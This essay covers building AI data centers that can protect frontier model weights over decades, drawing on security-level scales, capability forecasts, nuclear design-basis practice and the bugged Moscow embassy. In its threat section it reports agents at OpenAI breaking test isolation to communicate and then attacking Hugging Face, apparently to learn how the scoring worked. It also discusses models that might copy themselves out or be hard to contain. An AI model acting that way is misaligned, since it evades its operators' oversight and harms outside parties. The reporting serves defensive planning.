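# Building AI data centers for the most dangerous model they may later host

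## What an AI data center is and how long each part of it lasts

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. It differs from an ordinary data center mainly in that its equipment draws more power in the same space. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one NVIDIA server with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and that a single rack of such equipment can draw more than 100 kilowatts. Power, cooling and cabling therefore dominate the design, and the builder has to settle them well before anyone installs a chip.

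A model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust billions of weights until the model performs well. The weights of a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, fill terabytes of storage. Inference means running a trained model, as when the chips use the weights to compute an answer to a user's question. Hosting a model means storing its weights in a facility and training or running it there.

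Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. According to a report on protecting weights from theft (RAND, 2024), training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Much of the protection for the weights is physical, including walls, locked rooms, cables and the chips themselves, and builders choose a good part of it years before the model exists.

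### The layers, from the outside in

The outermost layer is the site and its power connection, which includes the land, a high-voltage line, and substations that step the voltage down. On the largest campuses, building the power connection has become a utility project in its own right. At the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in southern Ohio, which OpenAI leased in August 2026, the later phases depend on roughly 50 miles of new 765-kilovolt line. Such equipment normally serves major power stations, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

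The next part is the shell, which is the building itself. It houses the electrical plant, which includes switchgear, transformers, batteries that supply power during an outage, and units that distribute power among the racks. The cooling plant beside it consists of pumps, pipes and chillers. Dense AI racks give off more heat than moving air can practically carry away, so operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips.

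Very fast internal links join thousands of chips so that they can work on one model together, while external links connect the facility to staff, customers and other sites. Training depends most on the internal links. Inference for the public needs the external links open all the time, and RAND points out that this limits how far a company can isolate a model it is selling. A building meant only for training could in principle operate with much less external traffic. OpenAI wants to use PORTS-Pike for both training and inference.

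The innermost hardware is the racks, the servers in them and the chips in the servers. The models run on this hardware, and an operator can swap one model for another without changing the building.

### How long each layer lasts

The lifetimes of the physical layers come from a cost model of a data center's whole life, built by Stojkovic and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Microsoft. For AI models, the source is the public record of releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, a preview of o1 in September 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Leaving out smaller releases and other companies, that is four releases in the 29 months after GPT-4, or about one every seven months.

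| Layer | Lifetime or replacement cycle | Generations in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Site, power connection, shell, electrical and cooling plant | 15–30 years | about 1 |
| Network | 7–10 years | 2–3 |
| Racks, servers and chips | 3–6 years | 3–7 |
| Frontier models from one company | about 7 months | more than 30 |

The hardware row combines two figures from the researchers, a three-to-five-year period for writing off the equipment and a four-to-six-year cycle of deployment and upgrade. Neither figure measures how long a chip keeps working. Operators can move older GPUs to less demanding jobs, so a building may hold several generations at once, each with different security features.

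An estimate of 15 to 30 years looks low for the site. The Atomic Energy Commission chose the PORTS-Pike site for a uranium enrichment plant in 1952 because of its power and water. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the developer's filing, which says the transmission lines there have spare capacity partly because that plant retired. The power connection has outlasted the plant and will soon serve a second large customer.

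On these figures, a data center that opened in 2016 has between five and twenty years of service left. A large language system of that year, Google's neural translation model, had about 200 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025, has more than 2 trillion, a ten-thousandfold increase in nine years. Stojkovic and colleagues expect that growth to slow, and perhaps to stop in the medium term. But size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better methods produce stronger models on the same chips. Nobody designing a data center in 2016 was planning to protect model weights that a foreign intelligence service might badly want.

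In the same cost model, servers are the largest yearly cost for a representative 10-megawatt facility with about 500 servers, followed by energy. The building is among the smallest. At the researchers' unit prices, the servers cost roughly $190 million, compared with $70 million for power equipment and $25 million for cooling. Economizing on the building therefore reduces only a small part of the budget, and the building is the part of the facility that will last longest.

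### The lease at PORTS-Pike

OpenAI (2026) put the size of its lease at about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, which is power for the computing equipment alone, over a term of 20 years. Press reports gave the size as 10 gigawatts, as did *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The developer, SB Energy, used the same number for the complex in its federal permitting notice. Ten gigawatts is roughly the new generating capacity that the developers plan to build to supply it.

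The buildings are due to be handed over at different times. Baxtel's *SB Energy*, an entry in an industry directory, lists 17 buildings in four construction phases from 2028 to 2032, with a separate 20-year lease for each building. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of power in 2028, largely through existing grid equipment. If each lease runs from the day its building is ready, the first leases end in 2048 and the last in 2052.

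Several parties supply the layers:

- Land: SB Energy, a SoftBank company, has assembled private farmland and has leased part of the old enrichment site from the US Department of Energy.
- Power: the utility AEP Ohio is developing the new line and substations, and SB Energy pays for them. A SoftBank affiliate would operate about 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants for a vehicle that the US Department of Commerce and a Japanese state-bank entity own jointly. As of November 2026 nobody had financed or built those plants.
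- Shell: SB Energy builds, owns and operates the buildings, and delivers them ready for racks, with power distribution and cooling in place.
- Chips: NVIDIA is the exclusive supplier.

NVIDIA has also guaranteed part of the lease and power payments behind the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion, in case OpenAI fails to pay. Its reasons depend on the mismatch in the table. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, NVIDIA estimates that one generation of equipment for that first portion is about 1.5 million GPUs, worth $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and expects to sell several generations into the same shells over 20 years. It also says another cloud provider or AI lab could take the space if OpenAI left. The builder therefore can't be sure what model the data center will later host or which company will own it.

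Very little is fixed so far. Cape Fear Advisors describes satellite images from late October and early November 2026 that show cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations. In August OpenAI described the site design as not yet final. In its announcement, OpenAI makes commitments on water, energy costs, local jobs and annual reporting, and promises a technical paper with NVIDIA on reliability, but says nothing about protecting weights. This omission is weak evidence about the actual plans, since companies seldom advertise their defenses and OpenAI wrote the announcement mostly for the people of Pike County.

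### Five levels of security

People in the field mostly use RAND's scale to discuss how well a facility protects weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class as what it takes to stop those attackers.

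- SL1 can likely stop amateurs: hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop professional opportunists, meaning skilled individuals, or capable groups that are not trying very hard at this particular target.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. RAND includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies and well-funded terrorist organizations.
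- SL4 can likely stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of the sort such a body can mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

SL5 differs from SL4 largely in how much priority the attacker gives the target. A state that runs a hundred ordinary operations a year can also pick one target and spend years on it, using its best people and tools it has not used before.

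Each level includes everything below it. The first two levels are mostly software and good habits, such as encryption, access logs and multifactor logins, along with guards at the door. SL3 adds sweeps for hidden devices and strict limits on who can touch the weights. SL4 adds many measures that involve the hardware and the rooms, including isolated storage for the weights, physical limits on how fast data can leave, special equipment at every external connection, and protection against the simplest kinds of eavesdropping on electromagnetic signals. From SL4 on, decisions made during construction start to limit what security is possible.

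RAND offers the lists as a starting point, not a compliance standard. Its scale covers people stealing or copying weights, but not a model that acts against its own operators. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that defenders should treat the model as a new kind of insider that might copy itself out of the facility or take control of it. Thiergart doubts that any design could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but values strong containment for the extra time it would provide.

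Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, and estimated in that talk where the companies stood in May 2025. Most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were well below all of these levels. This was one informed person's impression, since Thiergart said the companies do not publish their standing, and it is now eighteen months old. Developers may have advanced since, but SL5 was a long way off, and Thiergart said the industry was not on track even to have it as an option.

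The task force wanted American labs to have that option within three years, or by about mid-2028. The first PORTS-Pike building is due that same year. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one to two years, and said a company might not be able to serve a model to the public at SL5 at all.

### Three decisions for the builder

Whoever approves the drawings for an AI data center has to answer three questions. The first is which models to design for, because the building will still be standing some thirty model releases after it opens. The second is what to install now. Installing every protection at the start risks wasting money on threats that never come, while leaving it all for later assumes that a crew can open up a running facility and add what is missing. The third is who pays. At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy will own the building and OpenAI will own the model weights, but if a state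 steals the weights, much of the harm will fall on people who signed none of the 17 leases.

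## Choosing which future model to design for

A design basis is a written statement of what a facility must withstand. Bridge designers might specify a flood that comes once in a hundred years. AI data center designers have to specify how capable a model the building may host and which attacks such a model would attract or attempt.

Designing for today's best model plus a margin works badly, because operators replace the chips several times in a building's life and developers keep finding better ways to train models.

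### Why one building hosts ever stronger models

Algorithmic progress means better training methods and data, which let a developer reach a given capability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it goes. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then fitted a simple equation:

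capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the methods. Families of models that share one training recipe give an estimate of k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)).

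A sixfold gain each year compounds to 7,776 over five years. At that rate, a hall that kept the same chips could then train a model that would take about 7,800 times the hall's computation with today's methods. If replacing the chips once also tripled the computation available from the same power supply, the total would pass 23,000.

Developers themselves say that methods matter more than hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability. Most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

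The number of chips in a building is a poor guide to what it may later host. Suppose a building can supply only a hundredth of the computation used to train today's best model. If the computation needed to match that model keeps falling sixfold a year, the building could train an equally capable one about two and a half years from now. It could run a copy trained elsewhere much sooner.

### What a 7,800-fold gain means

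The 7,800-fold gain over five years equals 1.5 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, or about 1.4 times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They also fitted a relationship between their scale and the length of the tasks that a model can finish, in which 1.5 units corresponds to tasks roughly 250 times as long. None of these figures measures harm, so a 7,800-fold gain does not mean that a model is 7,800 times as dangerous. Harm tends to increase in steps. A model that can almost break into a well-defended network does little damage there, but a slightly better one may do a great deal.

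The sixfold rate is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and the upper end would compound to about 300 million-fold over five years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a much lower rate by training small models on the published recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design, which multiply to 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, the five-year gain would be about 24-fold.

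Part of the gap probably comes from the size of the training runs. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's 10^26. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at every size because they lacked the data to test that assumption.

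More recent evidence suggests a faster rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate on a later version of the same capability scale nearly doubled in April 2024. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen computer code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

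METR, a group that evaluates AI models, provides the most direct look inside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026) summarizes the assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reporting that capability at Anthropic grew about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI doing AI research is probably the main reason it is still growing that fast. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in research computing is counted.

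### Threats that grow with capability

More valuable models attract more capable thieves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main case is a company close to fully automating AI research. By then, much of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the company, so a thief who copied it would gain that research ability as well as the product.

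A rival that can't copy a model may try to disable it instead. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on March 1, 2026 that damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. The drones damaged the structures and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. An attacker can take a large cluster offline without reaching the chips by wrecking the cooling or the power transformers. Quieter sabotage, such as tampering with training data, could make the model untrustworthy without damaging the building.

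Insiders become more dangerous too, even if they are no more dishonest than before. Cotra reports informal estimates from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Self-reports are weak evidence, but a dishonest employee with the same access gets the same boost, whatever its true size.

The model itself may also act against its operators, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) through a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data.

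For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

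The agents worked as a large group, so a design basis of one clever program looking for a way out is too weak. They also acted entirely over network connections, so thicker walls would have made no difference.

Unreleased models may be even harder to contain. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. These are accounts from unnamed people, not measurements, so they can't support a precise requirement. But staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do, the strongest model in a data center may be one the public never sees, and designing for the best released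 model would not be enough. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

### Four decision rules on one table

Suppose a builder considers four designs for one building. The first, a basic design, has ordinary commercial security. The second, a ready design, adds cheap features, such as spare space and conduit, that let a crew install stronger protection later. The third is the ready design with one hall hardened from the start, and the fourth hardens the whole building.

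There are three possible futures for a data center. In the modest one, it only ever hosts models that no state would try very hard to steal. In the strong one, some time after opening, it starts hosting a model worth years of a state's effort to steal. In the extreme one, from opening day, it hosts a model that can do AI research unaided and may work against its operators.

The costs below are invented and include extra construction, later retrofits and likely losses, in millions of dollars. A design's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best design for that future. The last column gives each design's largest regret.

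| Design | Modest | Strong | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 900 | 3,000 | 2,300 |
| Ready | 50 | 250 | 1,500 | 800 |
| Ready, one hardened hall | 200 | 300 | 900 | 200 |
| Fully hardened | 600 | 600 | 700 | 600 |

Planning for the expected model means picking one forecast and building the cheapest design for it. A builder who expects the strong future chooses the ready design, and one who expects the modest future chooses the basic design. The choice depends entirely on that forecast, and the basic design costs $3 billion if the forecast is far enough off.

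Planning for the worst plausible model leads to the fully hardened building, because its largest cost, $700 million, is the lowest of the four. This rule doesn't account for how likely the worst case is, so it would lead to the same choice even if the extreme future had one chance in a million.

Minimizing the largest regret picks the ready design with one hardened hall. This rule counts the cost of over-building, but its choice still depends mainly on the extreme column. If the hardened-hall design cost more than $1,300 million in the extreme future, instead of $900 million, the rule would pick the fully hardened building.

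Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers developed for long-range policy, is a method for finding a design that does acceptably across many futures. The analyst tests a candidate, finds the conditions under which it fails, and changes the design. If the owner can bear a loss of at most $1 billion, the basic and ready designs both fail in the extreme future. The analyst might then add one hardened hall to the ready design.

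The analyst can then calculate how likely the extreme future must be to justify a different choice. On these numbers, full hardening has a lower average cost than the single hardened hall only if the extreme future is more than 60 percent likely. The plain ready design has a lower average cost than the hall only if that probability is below a threshold of 8 to 20 percent, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other futures. The hall has the lowest average cost anywhere between 20 and 60 percent, so the owner and the security chief can agree to build it even if their estimates differ within that range.

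Robust decision-making suits this problem best, because nobody can give the extreme future a probability that others would accept. The worst-case rule is still useful for features that cost little now and that nobody could add later. The hardened hall is worth building only if the operator actually keeps the dangerous model inside it.

### How nuclear regulators set a design-basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced a version of this problem for decades. It defines a design-basis threat, the attack that a nuclear plant's owner must be able to defeat. Commission staff study what terrorist groups have done and could do, consult the intelligence agencies, and recommend changes to the commissioners, who decide. The public rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may come in several groups with inside help. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.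 The number of attackers and their weapons are secret. In 2003, after the September 11 attacks, the commission required plants to defend against a stronger threat, and it wrote the change into its regulations in 2007. Mock attackers test each plant about every three years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant owners to defend only against threats that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle, and a separate rule excuses them from designing against attack by an enemy of the United States. The government is responsible for threats beyond that limit. The commission's 2007 rule excluded aircraft attacks, but since 2009 designers of new reactors have had to assess the impact of a large airliner, because they can still change the layout before construction.

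AI builders can copy the procedure, but not its limit on the threats a company must handle itself. The main adversary for model weights is a hostile state, and no government has formally taken responsibility for the part of the threat that a private company can't meet. Thiergart and colleagues concede that some of their requirements only approximate what governments can do, and that companies may eventually need government involvement, for example in vetting staff.

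The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from the draft threat after the nuclear industry objected. It said the process gave the appearance of industry influence. For AI data centers, assessors should therefore finish describing the threat in writing before those paying for the building see the price.

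### Objections

Forecasts may disagree so widely that a design basis is only a guess in official language. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, compares trends in the length of software tasks that models can complete. Over five years, that length grows about 380-fold if it doubles every seven months, and about 145,000-fold if it doubles every three and a half months. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, before the first PORTS-Pike building opens. This objection rules out any design basis that depends on a point forecast, but it is much weaker against one that specifies a capability and depends only on whether the probability of that capability is above or below a break-even figure.

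A harder problem is that the worst case has no limit, because for any protection, someone can describe a model that gets past it. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) suggest starting from a finite list of losses that the owner can't accept, and only then asking who might cause them. "The weights leave the building" is one loss, however many attackers might attempt it. They applied this method to an AI data center under attack by a state and arrived at a demanding design, with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what comes in.

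The building won't be able to hold every future model safely, and the design basis should say so. It also needs to set a hosting limit, a capability level above which the operator will not run a model there.

The most dangerous model may well be hosted elsewhere. A developer could keep its strongest system at one special site and use its other buildings to serve customers. Brookings similarly asks which workloads belong in which places, and under what conditions, when it discusses overseas data centers. For many buildings this objection is right, and a modest design basis with a low hosting limit is enough. The objection is weaker for a building with a 20-year lease, because the tenant may change and better methods keep making earlier frontier capabilities achievable in smaller data halls. The special site also won't exist if every builder assumes that someone else will build it.

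### Writing the design basis down

A usable design basis fits on a page. It should describe what the model can do, since parameter counts and training computation go out of date. It should give the probability as a range and name the people who supplied it.

The revision triggers need the most care because companies handle them badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. The median score was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies relied on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The study recommends pairing thresholds so that if a measured risk reaches one level, protection must reach another, with a safety margin between them.

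The margin between the trigger and the danger point depends on a feature's lead time, which is the time between deciding to have it and having it in working order. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch on full protection within six months. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, so the trigger for a feature that takes six months has to be at least 0.28 units below the danger point, about a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A feature that takes three years needs a margin of 1.65 units, which is more than the whole distance between those two models. If progress has doubled in speed, both margins double. No one can set a sensible trigger that far ahead, so features with long lead times have to be in the data center's original design.

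Triggers will also sometimes be wrong. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for spotting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. A trigger of this kind should therefore start a review with a deadline rather than a construction project. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses as a way to pace the whole industry, does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that has driven much of the recent progress. Because each measure has its own weakness, using several triggers is safer than using one.

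The example below is for a building that opens in 2028. Its probability range is a placeholder for the owner's own figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do most of a leading lab's research without supervision, and can break into well-defended networks. |
| Threats | A state operation of 1,000 specialists with $1 billion and several years; an employee with legitimate access; thousands of copies of the model working together; an attack on power or cooling. |
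| Date | Long-lead features work on opening day. Full protection works within six months of a decision to host such a model. |
| Probability | 20 to 60 percent that the building hosts such a model by 2033, with the forecasters' names and the date they answered. |
| Hosting limit | The operator runs no model above this capability here, and none at this capability until full protection has passed its tests. |
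| Triggers for a review within 30 days | A tested model comes within 0.3 units of the stated capability; a developer announces that AI has doubled its rate of progress; agents escape a test environment at any major lab; the tenant, the chip generation or the use of the building changes. |

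## Telling what must be built in from what can be added later

A design basis doesn't show which protections have to exist on opening day. An owner can install some of them as easily in year five as in year one, but can get others only by pulling the building apart. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. How much more does the feature cost to add later? Only the difference counts, because the owner pays the basic price either way.
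2. How long does it take to add? The lead time includes permits, back-ordered parts, testing and staff training as well as the building work.
3. How long must the facility stop while a crew does the work?
4. How well does the late version work? A barrier fitted around existing pipes and doors may have gaps that a barrier built with the walls wouldn't have.
5. Can anyone restore trust once outsiders have had access? An inspector can find a hidden device but can't prove that no others remain.

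Stopping a data center is expensive even if no customer leaves. The servers in Stojkovic and colleagues' model facility cost $190 million. An owner who writes them off over four years loses about $130,000 for every day they sit idle, or roughly $8 million in two months. The owner can avoid most of that loss by doing the work between one generation of chips and the next, when the hall is empty anyway. But if the owner replaces the chips every four years, the chance that a replacement falls within any given six months is only one in eight.

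### Three classes of feature

An owner with enough money can accept the extra cost and lost running time of a late installation. The other three answers can rule one out however much the owner can spend. A feature that takes three years to add is no help to an owner who gets six months' warning, unless the operator respects the hosting limit and keeps the dangerous model out until the work is finished. The owner then has to wait to host that model. Even a feature that can be added quickly is no help if the late version is too weak for the design basis, or if it goes into a room that nobody can trust.

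Each feature therefore belongs in one of three classes:

- Install it at construction if a late version would arrive too late, work too poorly or sit in an untrustworthy room, and no cheap preparation would change that. If a late version is possible but costs far more, likely need can also justify installing it early.
- Make a readiness provision if a late version would work, but only if the builder leaves something for it now, such as floor space, a clear route for pipes or a slab that can bear heavy equipment.
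- Wait if a late version would be as good, arrive in time and cost little more. Waiting also makes sense when the technology is changing so fast that the owner would soon have to replace anything bought today.

Someone has to supervise a concrete pour during construction, because nobody can watch it afterward. Reserving land for extra equipment is a readiness provision, and software that logs who opened which file can usually be added later. Many features are harder to classify because nobody knows the answers to all five questions. For those features, a readiness provision is a reasonable hedge if it is cheap and shortens the later work.

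### How the SL5 Task Force chose what to put first

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025. A year later, its technical group had about 100 members, including security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and companies that rent out data center space. The task force built its draft standard around lead time. It wants to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching on SL5 within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months.

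Because the target is so short, a company has to start slow work before it decides that it needs SL5. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limited version 0.1, published in March 2026, to requirements that take years of planning: constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up the organization. They write that these "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent." The draft adds to SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the ordinary controls that SL5 also needs will come in later versions.

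Much of the slow work happens away from the building site. Chip makers have to include security features before a design goes to manufacture, so a customer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Preparing staff also takes a long time. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter protected rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A company that finished its building but had no cleared staff would miss the six-month target.

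Selecting by lead time addresses only one of the five questions. If a crew could fit a feature in four months but had to shut the hall throughout, the feature would meet the target, but the owner might still regret not installing it at the start. The draft also rarely gives a figure for a particular requirement's lead time, which makes the selection hard to check. Version 0.1 contains no measures aimed specifically at a model that acts against its operators. Thiergart and colleagues expect to add some, and think that defenses against states already provide much of the same protection. Until then, an owner whose design basis includes that threat has to apply the five questions without a published list of such measures.

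Others have taken up the idea of preparing early. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program, including work on facilities, to give the US government and industry the option of reaching SL5. NIST (2026) put the task force's draft on the agenda of a July workshop, along with a RAND standard for SL3.

### Whether an existing data center can be converted

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that owners probably can't convert existing data centers to SL5. Harris and Harris, who work at the AI and national security company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists. One security expert who often works with frontier labs told them that even SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment." The expert also thought moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, and several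 specialists in physical and personnel security agreed. Harris and Harris are more certain about emissions shielding, which they say designers must plan before construction.

By that estimate, a company that started work on SL4 in April 2025, when the estimate was published, would finish between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest.

These are opinions from interviews, mostly with unnamed people, and the public version has long redactions. Harris and Harris were also planning for a government-backed project to build superintelligence, and were asking what the best possible site would look like. They don't describe any attempted conversion that failed, and they recommend that the government fund quick trial retrofits as well as new prototypes, though they warn that some or all of these may fall short.

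They also describe a serious weakness that an owner could fix later. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators, who identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. One operator said that simple, cheap add-ons would block the least expensive versions of the attack. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't check either the attack or the remedy.

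The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, makes a milder claim. It concludes that building in protection at the outset is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting, and "sometimes necessary." This still allows for adding a good deal of protection later.

There is less engineering evidence than opinion on this question. In their design exercise, Comer and Young found that adding controls to a general-purpose facility "has limited upside." A retrofit would produce roughly that kind of facility, so their finding supports building new. But they compared broad choices on paper and didn't try to install anything in a working data hall.

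The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives some support to each side. It requires a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling around every room with network access to protected information, and calls for emissions shielding to be designed into the construction as far as practicable. Both requirements favor a new building. But the draft also requires shielded enclosures for the racks that handle the weights, and an operator could install those with the next generation of chips.

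Much of the disagreement about converting existing data centers depends on whether the systems that hold the weights need isolation by rack, by room or by building, which is not yet settled. If isolating racks is enough, a crew could do much of the work during an ordinary chip replacement. If the whole building has to be separate, an owner whose protected hall shares a building with ordinary customers will probably need a new building.

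None of these works reports a trial in a real hall. The evidence suggests that an owner probably can't convert a whole building, especially within six months. It is still unclear whether an owner could convert one room, and a trial would cost little compared with guessing wrong.

### The US embassy in Moscow

The US government once accepted an untrusted building and planned to make part of it secure later. In December 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union on how each country would build a new embassy in the other's capital. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, Soviet contractors would lay the foundations and build the structure with their own materials, and the Americans would finish the interior of the top four floors.

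Work on the eight-story office building of the US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that Soviet factories cast concrete parts off site with no Americans watching. At the site, 20 to 30 US Navy builders oversaw 800 or more Soviet workers. At the Soviet embassy site in Washington, about 30 Soviet inspectors watched roughly 100 American workers and accepted only concrete poured on site. US intelligence agencies thought they could neutralize any listening devices they found in the Moscow building.

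They were wrong. Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, gives the chronology in *Embassy Moscow* (1990). A Soviet defector revealed the bugging plan in 1980, and the US confirmed it in 1982 and 1983, but construction continued until August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) describes the building as "permeated" with eavesdropping devices.

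Removing the bugs proved impractical. Workers had turned steel reinforcing bars into transmitters and buried loose diodes, wrenches and pipes in the concrete to confuse detectors. Hyde reported that inspectors cut out so much material that engineers began to worry about the building's strength. A former diplomat said in an oral history from ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that there was "no way to cleanse the things."

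The remedies were all expensive. By 1987 the government had put $23 million into the office building. In 1990 the State Department asked for $270 million, more than half of it for security, to demolish the building down to the basement and rebuild. GAO reported that other options ranged from $222 million to $336 million. Hyde put the cost of replacing only the top three floors at $202 million, but warned that all such estimates were unreliable. Congress couldn't agree on any of the options. GAO calculated that delay and higher inflation had already added about $13 million to the cost of rebuilding.

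In December 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the American ambassador the plans for the bugging of the new US embassy in Moscow, along with some of the devices. He hoped the US could now finish the building and move in. The ambassador answered that people would assume the KGB had revealed three-quarters of the bugs and kept the rest secret, so even a full confession couldn't restore trust in the building.

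Congress approved a $240 million plan in October 1994. American contractors with top secret clearances demolished the building down to the slab of the sixth floor, then added four new floors and a penthouse. Armed guards escorted the materials into Russia. The embassy opened in May 2000, almost fifteen years after work had stopped, at a total cost of more than $370 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The $240 million was about ten times what the government had spent on the building by 1987, without adjusting for inflation. The rebuilding made only the upper part secure, and the lower floors were used for public and less sensitive work.

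Yet the old embassy, a converted apartment building that Soviet agents had bugged for decades, did contain a room that American officials trusted. George Shultz, later secretary of state, recalled a claustrophobic box with electronic protection around it, and was told it was the only place in Moscow secure enough for a private conversation. So the US could add a small secure space to a compromised building. But Hyde pointed out that people who work in a building every day don't save every sensitive remark for one uncomfortable room. An AI company that retrofits one small secure room will be similarly tempted to run its strongest model in the larger hall next door.

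The Moscow case is extreme because a hostile government supplied both the workers and the concrete, and nobody is proposing that for an American data center. But Harris and Harris report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain parts made in China. No commercial builder can control the whole supply chain from the mine to final installation, which a former intelligence official told them is the only way to guarantee safety.

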